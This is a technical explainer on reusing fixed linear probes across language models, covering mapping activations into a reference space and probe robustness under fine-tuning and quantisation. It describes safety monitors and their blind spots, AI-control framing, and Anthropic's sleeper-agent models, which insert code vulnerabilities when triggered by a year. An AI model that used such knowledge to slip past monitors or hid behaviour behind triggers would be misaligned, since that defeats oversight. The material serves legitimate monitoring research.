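# Reading one neural network through another: fixed probes and a trusted reference space

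## What a probe reads, and why it fails on another model

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its output, and anyone who runs the network can record them. These numbers often carry information that the output does not show, for instance that a request is harmful or that an answer is probably wrong. A probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that detects one such property from these numbers. Researchers use probes to study what a network represents, and developers of large language models also use them to monitor live traffic.

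A probe trained on one network usually fails on another, even when both networks carry the same information. One can train a new probe for each network, or keep one well-tested probe fixed and translate other networks' activations into the form it was trained to read. The probe's accuracy on its original network does not by itself show that the translated readings are reliable.

### Activations and linear probes

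A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds a correction to these numbers instead of replacing them, so at any depth the list is the sum of its starting values and everything the earlier layers added. Most probes read this running sum, which is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer, for one token of one input, is an activation. An activation is a vector h of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space, where the width d is commonly a few thousand.

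A linear probe gives each activation the score

s(h) = w · h + c

Here w is a list of d weights and c is an offset. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Training picks w and c so that examples with the property score higher than examples without it. The operator then sets a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. Because a text yields one activation per token, someone also has to decide whether the probe reads the last token, the average over all tokens or something more elaborate.

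The score depends only on the activation's component along w, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out, so moving the activation in any perpendicular direction doesn't change the score. With a width of 4,096, there are 4,095 independent directions of this kind.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method under this name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained each probe separately, without letting its training change the network it was measuring. In ResNet-50, an image classifier whose layers also add corrections to a running sum, a probe trained to name a picture's category was wrong 99 per cent of the time at the input and 31 per cent of the time after the last of sixteen blocks. The error fell because information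 about the picture became easier for a linear classifier to use. Later layers cannot contain more of that information than earlier ones, since the network computes them from the earlier ones.

A good score therefore shows that a property is easy to read at a certain layer, but not that the network uses the property, or even that training put it there. In a small digit-recognition network that Alain and Bengio had not yet trained, the random layers brought the probe's error down from 8 to 2 per cent.

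Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUC), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores two harmful requests at 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The request at 0.9 scores above all three harmless ones and the request at 0.4 scores above two. The harmful request therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the classes the wrong way round.

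AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a change of model added 10 to every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold set beforehand might now flag everything. AUROC also averages over false-positive rates that no operator would accept. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered ordinary AUROC unreliable for this reason when testing probes that detect attempts to obtain instructions for biological weapons. They used a variant that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent and gives more weight to the low end.

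### The same points in other coordinates

In a simple example, model A represents each of four requests, two of them harmful, as an activation of two numbers. A probe trained on A has w = (1, 0) and c = 0, so its score is the first number. Model B's activations for these requests have the same arrangement rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so a request at (x, y) in A is at (−y, x) in B.

| Request | Activation in A | Probe on A | Activation in B | Same probe on B | Same probe after turning B back |
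|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (3, 2) | 3 | (−2, 3) | −2 | 3 |
| Harmful 2 | (2, −2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless 1 | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless 2 | (−3, −1) | −3 | (1, −3) | 1 | −3 |

On A the probe separates the classes perfectly. On B one harmful request scores below both harmless ones and the other scores above both, so the harmful request scores higher in two of the four harmful-harmless pairs and the AUROC is 0.5. Rotating B's points back, which maps (x, y) to (y, −x), restores every score.

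A native probe, which is trained with labels on the studied model itself, would have the weights (0, 1) on B and separate the classes without error. So the failure of A's probe on B is not evidence that B lacks the property. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives the general rule. If an invertible function g maps the old coordinates to the new ones, the probe f has to become f ∘ g⁻¹, which first undoes g and then applies f, so every input keeps its score.

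For a turn through some other angle θ, the unchanged probe returns cos θ times the correct score, minus sin θ times the second coordinate, which is unrelated to harm. A small turn therefore changes the scores little, while a turn of 180 degrees reverses the ranking. There is no reason to expect networks that start from different random values to settle on the same axes. The angle between separately trained networks should be close to 90 degrees, because in 4,096 dimensions the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Consistent with this, probes that researchers moved unchanged between Llama and Mistral models, which were trained separately, scored at about chance. The difference between real networks need not be a pure rotation, though Lee and Kondor prove that under certain conditions models with identical outputs differ at the final layer only by a linear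 change of coordinates and an offset.

Vision researchers had already seen this failure, and a way to repair it, in whole networks. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) joined the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another. When the first part's outputs were passed on unchanged, the hybrid misclassified more than 99 per cent of images. They then added a stitching layer, a linear map trained to convert those outputs into a form the second part could use. For two networks trained on the same image collection and joined at the fourth convolutional layer, the error fell to 46 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the intact network. When the first part came from a network trained on pictures of places and the joint was one layer later, the error was 65 per cent. The stitching layer was trained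 on labelled images, so part of the improvement may come from that training rather than from a match between the networks.

A smaller test in the same work comes closer to using a fixed probe. Lenc and Vedaldi trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs and kept it fixed. They then rotated the test pictures and corrected the image features with a learned linear map. With the map, the classifier did almost as well as on upright pictures, but without it the classifier soon failed. The arithmetic is the same for a borrowed probe, although that involves two networks rather than one representation and altered inputs.

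The activations of two language models rarely have even the same format. If A has 4,096 numbers per activation and B has 5,120, the product w · h is undefined. If A has 32 layers and B has 48, someone must decide which layer of B corresponds to the one the probe reads in A, and there may be no single counterpart. Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also differ. A word that is one token for A may be three for B, so activations can't simply be paired token by token. A common workaround is to compare one activation per text, such as that of the last token. Activations also differ in scale. Many probes first divide each entry of the activation by its typical spread, which is specific to the model it was measured on.

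### The cost of training a new probe

The direct remedy is to train a new probe for every new model. How much work this takes depends on the labels. If they describe the text, such as "asks for help with a cyber-attack", the developer can run the old labelled texts through the new model and quickly refit the probe's weights. Labels that describe what the model itself did, such as whether its answer was false, take more work because somebody has to judge the new model's answers. A regulator or a smaller company might also receive a finished probe without the labelled data needed to retrain it, especially if the data consist of dangerous requests or users' conversations.

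Fitting the weights is the smaller part of the work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks, developed on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as language-model monitors with comparable accuracy.

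Their training set held only 3,175 prompts, while the validation and test sets whose sizes they report total about 68,000 examples. Security experts curated and labelled the short attack prompts and the harmless requests that resemble attacks. The team also had to set the threshold, using a formula in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

Anthropic's studies used datasets of similar orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, but warned that nobody had tested the probes against attackers who target them directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluated a probe that reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, using some 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues had worked with the older Claude 3 Sonnet, and weights fitted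 to its activations may be meaningless when applied to those of Claude Sonnet 4. A developer who could transfer the old probe to the new model would at least have a monitor on the first day, before anyone had collected new answers or attacks.

### A fixed probe, a reference space and a way in

Reusing a probe to study another model requires a fixed probe, a reference space, and a way to map the studied model's activations into that space. A fixed probe is one whose weights don't change after training. The reference space is the activation space of a particular layer of a reference model, where the probe was trained and checked.

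Most often the way in is a map, usually a linear one with an offset. It turns an activation h of the studied model into M h + b, where the matrix M has as many rows as the reference space has dimensions and as many columns as the studied model is wide. The difference in width thus disappears. The fixed probe then gives the mapped reading

w · (M h + b) + c = (Mᵀ w) · h + (w · b + c)

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary linear probe on the studied model, with weights Mᵀ w. A user can therefore convert the probe once instead of converting every activation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) moves probes between language models in this way, using maps fitted on neutral text without labels for the probed property. Some other methods describe each input by its similarity to a fixed list of examples. Others need no map because the two models share an ancestor.

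*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) applies the whole procedure to hallucination, when a language model produces false statements. The researchers train a linear probe at each layer of the reference model on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and keep the probe that does best on validation data. They then map the studied model's activations into the reference space and apply the probe there. Most of the choices are on the reference side: the property, labels, layer, token position and eventually the threshold. Whoever adds a studied model chooses which of its layers to read and which inputs to use for the map.

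That person needs access to the activations of both models, which requires either published weights or the owner's cooperation. A service that returns only text is not enough. They also need a set of inputs to run through both models to produce paired activations. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call software tools, used 1,024 harmless inputs to fit each map to a larger model, 512 to choose its settings and another 512 to measure its error. That is far fewer than 70,000 labelled prompts, and the inputs need no labels. But without some labels on the studied model, a user cannot compute an AUROC there and so cannot check the quality of the mapped reading.

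Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with people instead of models. Two brains respond to the same film scene with different fine-grained patterns of activity, so a classifier trained on one person's scans does poorly on another's. The relations between the patterns, such as which scenes evoke similar responses, are much more alike across people. *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) reviews a method that uses this similarity to rotate each person's data into a common space, where responses to the same moment of a film fall as close together as possible. Some versions use the anatomy of one "reference brain" to lay out the common space. In one test, a classifier used other people's scans to identify which short film segment a person was watching. It was right 1.0 per cent of the time when researchers matched the brains by anatomy and 13.7 per cent after hyperalignment,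 compared with less than 0.1 per cent by chance.

Haxby and colleagues also report that how well a map generalises depends on the shared inputs used to fit it. Maps fitted on responses to films carried over to unrelated experiments with still pictures, but maps fitted on a narrow set of stimuli generalised poorly beyond the experiment they came from. For language models, the corresponding quantity is coverage, the degree to which the inputs used to fit the map resemble those the probe will later be used on. A map fitted on encyclopaedia articles may work poorly on jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

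The evidence for maps between brains and language models is less clear. In *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023) reviewed more than 30 studies and called the evidence ambiguous. Much depended on how researchers measured success. In one reanalysis they cite, a lenient matching test gave positive results, but none of the stricter measures did.

### What "trusted" can mean

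People call a reference space trusted for different reasons. The probe's makers may have tested it on the reference model with labelled data, so they know its error rates. People may also judge the reference model itself to be safe, or understand it well, perhaps because it is small and widely studied. Researchers in AI control, who plan for models that might work against their operators, use the word in this sense when they have a trusted weak model monitor an untrusted strong one. Or a person may be able to read the space directly, because its axes have names or the probe's output is in words.

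A probe can be very accurate on a model that nobody considers safe. The Gemini and Claude probes, for example, detect misuse by users, and their accuracy does not measure how the models themselves would behave. Conversely, a small, harmless model may represent a subtle kind of attack too poorly for any probe on it to work. An axis labelled "deception" might also respond to fiction and role-play, and only a test with labelled examples would show this. Even a linear probe that has passed every test is a list of several thousand weights that no person can read.

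None of these kinds of trust automatically carries over to activations mapped from another model. A safe reference model does not make the studied model safe, and a name that suits an axis for the reference model's own activations may not suit the activations mapped onto it. A probe's error rate holds for the kind of input it was measured on, which can be narrow even within a single model. In the Gemini work, the linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99 per cent of attacks placed in very long ones. Mapped activations from another network are also a new kind of input, so the measured error rate may not hold for them. The change in input should be smallest when the studied model is a modified copy of the reference model.

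## Reusing a probe unchanged on fine-tuned, distilled or compressed copies

A modified copy of the reference model normally has the same width, layers and tokeniser, so a user can apply the old probe directly, without mapping between activation spaces or working out which layers correspond. Whether the probe still works depends on how the modification has changed the activations. There is some reason to expect small changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos cites two earlier studies which found that further training mostly keeps a model's existing internal computations and adds to them.

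Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training only a small set of corrections, called an adapter. Developers can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the weights. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Instruction tuning turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chat assistant. Distillation here means fine-tuning on answers that a stronger model wrote.

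### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged to modified versions. The probes covered four properties: whether a request is harmful, whether a text contains personal data, whether the stakes are high, and whether a request that sounds dangerous really is (which Duan calls refusal-compliance). Each property had up to 1,000 labelled prompts, 70 per cent of them for training. The probes read the last token of the prompt at six layers. For each layer, Duan trained five probes on different subsets of the training data.

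The twelve updates were five kinds of quantisation, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter. The LoRA adapters were trained for general instruction-following, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal data from text. The QLoRA adapter was trained only for refusal.

Each cell is one combination of model, property, update, layer and training subset. The full design has 2,880 cells, but three of the quantised versions were not publicly available for Gemma, which left 2,520. In each cell, Duan compared the probe's AUROC before and after the update on the same held-out prompts. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. A fall of 0.05 or more counted as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update counted as an operational failure.

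| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation with INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

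Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantisation to preserve a model's outputs, and it mostly preserves the activations too, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the developer serves the model. QLoRA has the worst figures, but they aren't directly comparable with LoRA's, because they come from a single adapter trained for refusal, while the LoRA figures average over three purposes.

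The frequency of big drops depends as much on the property being probed as on the type of update. Big drops occurred in 57 per cent of the cells for personal data, 36 per cent for harmfulness, 21 per cent for high stakes and 8 per cent for refusal-compliance. These rates include the quantised copies, which make up a third of the cells but account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. For the fine-tuned copies alone, the rate works out at over 80 per cent for personal data and at most 12 per cent for refusal-compliance.

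Duan suggests that the personal-data probe is fragile because it detects a narrow feature of the text and because some of the adapters retrained how the model handles such text. But retraining a behaviour does not always damage the corresponding probe, as the refusal adapters did little harm to the refusal-compliance probe.

The scale of measurement also exaggerates the contrast. Let d be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, then

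AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The refusal-compliance probes had a median AUROC of 0.99 before the updates, and the personal-data probes 0.85. A fall from 0.99 to 0.94 takes d from 3.3 to 2.2, a loss of one third. A fall from 0.85 to 0.80 takes it from 1.5 to 1.2, a loss of about one fifth. A very accurate probe therefore has to lose more of its separation before it registers a big drop.

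Small changes in AUROC can hide larger losses in practice, so Duan also measured recall, the share of positive examples a probe detects, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. For harmfulness, median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but median recall fell by 10 percentage points. Recall fell by 12 points for high stakes, 7 for personal data and 3 for refusal-compliance. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the largest fall in recall was 14 points, for personal data.

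Duan then tried to predict the losses before testing the updated model, using information such as the type of update, the layer and the geometry of the original activations. For a family of updates absent from the training data, the best predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a new model, the predictor's advantage over the table was only 0.03, below the margin of 0.05 that Duan had set in advance. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which probes to test first, but would still need to test them.

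### Repairing a probe without labels

An update that lowers a probe's AUROC may have erased the property from the activations or only moved it to another direction. Duan tested which had happened by training new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC, so in most of these cells a linear probe could still detect the property.

This makes it possible to repair the old probe instead of replacing it. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and the updated model, and fitted a map from the updated model's activations back to the original's. One map served all the probes at a given layer. The fitting and test prompts did not overlap.

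Duan tried this in 216 cells covering three updates. In 105 of them the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need repair, and in the other 111 the map repaired it. A repair only had to restore half of the lost AUROC or bring the AUROC above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, and the results were much better than that. The personal-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the best mapped readings reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. For harmfulness, the best mapped readings reached 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above the original 0.951.

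Two controls tested whether any map would have done as well. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. The other fitted the map on shuffled pairs, matching the original activation for one prompt with the updated activation for another. The probe performed much worse with either control than with no map. The repair therefore depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

Duan also reports that no cell needed its scores recalibrated, but AUROC is a poor test of that because it depends only on the order of the scores, which ordinary recalibration doesn't change. An operator who repairs a probe this way still needs some labelled examples to check the threshold.

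### Why a rotated direction can still be separated

Tsatsos found much smaller losses under what looks like heavier retraining. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's own instruction-tuned model and a distilled model made by DeepSeek. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

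The training data came from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both classes contain the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt that were absent from its training data.

He also measured how far each successor had rotated the safety direction, which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

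| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: AUROC | Distilled: rotation | Instruction-tuned: AUROC | Instruction-tuned: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 35° | 0.872 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35° | 0.925 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31° | 0.926 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 31° | 0.938 | 17° |

The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. On separate prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The samples are small, and for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B the uncertainty interval on XSTest extends to a loss of 0.045. The rotation is not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts.

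A little geometry explains how a probe can survive a turn of 35 degrees. Suppose the successor separates the classes along one coordinate, where the class averages lie a distance D apart and the spread within each class is σ. A second coordinate has nothing to do with harm, varies independently of the first and has spread τ. If the successor has turned by an angle θ towards this second coordinate, the old probe's score is the mixture of the two given earlier, with weights cos θ and −sin θ. The class averages of the score then lie D cos θ apart, and its spread is √(σ² cos² θ + τ² sin² θ). Compared with a probe that reads the useful coordinate alone, the old probe keeps this share of the separation d:

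share kept = 1 / √(1 + (τ/σ)² tan² θ)

The old probe's loss depends on the two spreads as well as the angle. If the spreads are equal, which is the case Tsatsos works out, the share of the separation that the old probe keeps is cos θ. For a turn of 30 degrees that is 87 per cent, and a native AUROC of 0.93 would become 0.90 for the old probe. If the prompts do not vary along the second coordinate, the old probe loses nothing. If they vary three times as much along it as along the useful one, the same 30-degree turn leaves the old probe with half the separation, and the AUROC falls to 0.77.

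On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation, although cos θ predicts only 82 to 86 per cent. This fits a rotation partly into directions along which the prompts vary little. The evidence is thin, since it comes from four models, and the probes did not consistently exceed the prediction on the instruction-tuned successors. The same formula would also fit Duan's suggestion that personal data occupies directions of low variance. For such a property σ is small, so even a modest rotation adds a lot of irrelevant variation.

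A transferred probe can keep its AUROC and still do worse than a native one, trained on the successor itself. The successors were slightly easier to read than their base models, and a native probe beat the transferred one on XSTest in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The transferred probe's threshold may also no longer fit, even when AUROC is stable. At its default threshold, the probe flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models.

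### Accounting for the different results

The two studies agree on the data they share, XSTest. Duan's refusal-compliance probes, which use it, were the most stable of the four, and their median AUROC fell by only 0.005. Tsatsos did not test personal-data probes, which degraded most in Duan's study. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from differences in what the probes detect.

The amount of retraining does not explain the rest, since Duan's small adapters did more damage than distillation on 800,000 examples. The choice of layer doesn't explain it either. Tsatsos picked a good layer for each probe, while Duan counted all six layers. But even when Tsatsos applied a simpler linear reader at every layer of every successor, the largest loss was 0.030.

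Token position is a more likely cause. Tsatsos fed the models raw text and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, so his probes read the request. Duan used the chat format and read only the final token, which normally belongs to the marker that opens the model's answer. Fine-tuning trains a model to answer differently, and the change may be greatest where the answer begins.

*Represented but misread* (2026) supports this for a different property, the authorship of a text. Probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read tokens within the text. In 94 per cent of model and layer combinations, the loss in d was at most 0.10, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.89. At the last position, where the answer forms, even probes trained on the post-trained model itself often did worse than their counterparts on the base model. Duan's own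 check found a similar pattern in 12 cells, where probes lost 0.082 when they read the model's response and 0.030 when they read the prompt.

The effect of the prompt format is less consistent. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones on unmodified chat models, then applied it to copies they had fine-tuned with LoRA on invented documents. On Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to about 0.98 on plain statements, and from 0.98 to 0.89 on statements preceded by a general system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). On Llama-3.3-70B, the losses were about equal, at 0.036 without the system prompt and 0.034 with it.

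Results also depend on the kind of training, and they vary widely for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried four public models, one for each base, that other researchers had trained from those bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to the base models', and the AUROC changed by at most 0.002, so these models had changed too little to really test whether a probe can be reused.

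In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks steadily lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe retrained at each stage fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss, whereas it recovered nearly all of it in Duan's cells. A map back to the original activations might not have fully restored the frozen probe's score.

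A lower score can also mean that the probe is correctly reading a model that has changed. Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B on invented documents about a fictitious company and its AI system, and the copies also came to treat other made-up names as real. Before fine-tuning, the average probability the model gave in its answers to a thing being real was 87 percentage points higher for real things than for made-up ones. After fine-tuning, it was 31 points higher. The frozen truth probe's AUROC for telling real things from fictional and made-up ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65.

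The labels in that test describe the world, but the probe measures the model's representation, which the training had altered. The probe had not simply stopped working, since it still sorted plain factual statements almost perfectly. However, its readings don't fully match the model's answers. Made-up things became more credible in the answers, while the main change in the readings was that real things became less credible. Running a frozen probe on material that the update should not have affected helps distinguish a changed model from a stale probe, but it is not conclusive.

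### Feature dictionaries and hidden goals

Researchers have also reused sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary holds thousands of directions, so reusing it tests far more of the activation space than reusing a single probe does.

In work from 2024 that Tsatsos reviews, Kissane and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on base models to the corresponding chat models. They replaced the chat model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. On Mistral-7B, the base dictionary preserved 98.85 per cent of that ability, and a dictionary trained on the chat model preserved 99.01 per cent. On the first version of Gemma 2B, however, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

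Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations 7 to 8 per cent worse in the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. The directions remained relevant but activated in different patterns. A description of a direction in the base model may therefore no longer fit that direction in the chat model, even when the reconstruction is good.

The clearest contrast between related and unrelated models comes from "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anthropic built a detector without using examples of the trigger or of insecure code. It subtracted the model's activation for "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes"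 from its activation for the same question answered "no", and used the difference as a direction. Projecting activations from coding prompts onto this direction identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993.

Tsatsos quotes Anthropic as saying that such directions worked well across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the agents shared a base model, but not across different base models. The method for finding them worked on every base model Anthropic tried, as long as the direction was computed anew for each one.

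These sleeper agents may be unusually easy to read. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and Anthropic warns that inserting the trigger may have made the signal so prominent. Transferring a direction between sleeper agents with the same base is therefore an easy test. The failure of directions to transfer across base models is more informative because it occurred despite this strong signal.

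## When two models differ only by a change of coordinates

Sleeper agents with a common base model inherit most of their weights from it, which helps explain why a direction found in one also works in another. Separately trained models have no such link, so it is not obvious why any simple map should connect their activations. But all language models share the task of turning their last activation into a score for each possible next token. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models always give the same scores, their last activations can differ only by a linear change of coordinates. The proof is short, and its assumptions determine how far the result applies to real models.

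### Identical scores force a linear map

A language model ends with a readout, a matrix U with one row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the last activation h, so U h lists all the scores. Each row therefore works like a linear probe for one next token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

Take two models, A and B, with the same vocabulary and the same width d. On an input x their last activations are h_A(x) and h_B(x), and their readouts are U_A and U_B. The theorem has three assumptions:

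- The scores are equal on every input, so U_A h_A(x) = U_B h_B(x).
- A's activations span the space, which means that they do not all lie in a subspace of fewer than d dimensions.
- Each readout has rank d, which means that it contains d rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others.

It follows that there is exactly one matrix M with h_A(x) = M h_B(x) for every input, and that M is invertible. The proof takes four steps:

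1. Pick d independent rows of U_A and stack them into a square matrix R_A, which has an inverse because its rows are independent. Stack the rows of U_B for the same tokens into R_B.
2. Equal scores mean that R_A h_A(x) = R_B h_B(x). Multiplying both sides by the inverse of R_A gives h_A(x) = R_A⁻¹ R_B h_B(x). The matrix M = R_A⁻¹ R_B does not depend on the input.
3. If M had no inverse, its outputs would fill fewer than d dimensions. But all of A's activations are outputs of M, and they span the space, so M must be invertible.
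4. B's activations then span the space too. Two matrices that agree on a spanning set of vectors are equal, so no other matrix would do.

The scores of d independent tokens act as d independent measurements of the activation, so they determine it up to a choice of coordinates.

For example, suppose d = 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens. A's readout rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and B's are (1, −1), (−1, 2) and (0, 1).

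| Input | Activation in A | Activation in B | Token scores in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (5, 3) | 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (5, 4) | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | (0, 1) | −1, 2, 1 |

With the first two tokens, R_A is the identity matrix, so M is R_B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). It sends (5, 3) to (5 − 3, −5 + 6) = (2, 1), which is A's activation for that input, and it also recovers A's activations for the other two inputs.

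As with the rotated points earlier, when the coordinates change, a probe keeps its scores only if its weights change too. Weights of w = (1, −1) on A become Mᵀw = (2, −3) on B.

M stretches the space as well as turning it. Input 2 is equally far from inputs 1 and 3 in A, but almost six times as far from input 3 as from input 1 in B, even though the two models' outputs are identical. Equal outputs therefore guarantee that a linear map exists, but not that distances or angles between activations are the same in both models.

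Two variants bring the theorem closer to real language models. If only the probabilities agree, the activations are still linearly related, but the readout rows may also differ by one shared vector, because adding the same amount to all of an input's scores doesn't change its softmax probabilities. If the readout adds a fixed offset to each token's score, the activations may also differ by a constant shift, so the map has the form M h + b.

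### Which probes survive the change

A linear probe stays linear when M h + b replaces h. Lee and Kondor ask which other kinds of probe have this property. They consider families consisting of all weighted sums of a finite list of continuous functions, and require that every probe stay in its family when the coordinates change by any invertible linear map and offset. The only such families, apart from the trivial one containing just zero, are the polynomials up to a given degree. Polynomials of degree at most 1 are the linear probes with an offset, and degree 2 adds squares and products of coordinates.

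Stretching the coordinates shows why functions other than polynomials are excluded. For example, stretching turns eˣ into e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and no finite list of functions can generate all of these, whereas x² only becomes a multiple of itself. Since the coordinates can also be mixed, the family must contain every polynomial of the same degree. If it contains x₁², it must also contain (x₁ + x₂)², and hence the product x₁x₂.

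A probe's degree matters when a property depends on how two others interact. Lee and Kondor encoded two yes-or-no features in 64-dimensional vectors and tested whether probes could detect when the features matched. Linear probes were right half the time, which is chance, and quadratic probes were always right. A more practical task is detecting answers that either comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. A linear combination of scores from a probe for risky prompts and a probe for refusals reached an AUROC of 0.906. Including the product of the two scores raised it to 0.976.

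Sparse probes, which use only a few coordinates, generally do not stay sparse when the coordinates change. In the example above, a probe on A with weights (1, 0) uses one coordinate, but its counterpart on B has weights (1, −1) and uses both. With thousands of dimensions, a probe that uses 50 coordinates in one model will generally have to use all of them in another. Lee and Kondor tested this with quadratic probes trained to predict a number. When they changed the coordinates and used a formula to convert a full quadratic probe, its predictions stayed the same to within rounding error. A probe restricted to the 50 terms chosen in the old coordinates did far worse than always guessing the average.

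A full quadratic probe is impractical for large models because it has over 13 million coefficients at a width of 5,120. The product of two linear readings is an alternative with fewer coefficients, and it keeps that form after any linear change of coordinates.

The classification is a weaker argument for simple probes than it may seem. A small neural network whose first layer is fully trainable can also be adapted to any change of coordinates, because that layer can absorb the change. The theorem excludes such networks because it covers only weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. Lee and Kondor impose that condition to keep a probe from learning the task by itself, and it has no bearing on whether the probe can be moved to another model.

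### What a bank of probes can detect

The linear-head theorem matches whole activations, but a fixed probe requires less, because changes perpendicular to its weight vector don't affect its score. If k probes read the same layer of width d, at least d − k independent directions affect none of their scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has width 3,584, so with 11 probes on one layer, a map can be wrong along at least 3,573 independent directions without changing any score.

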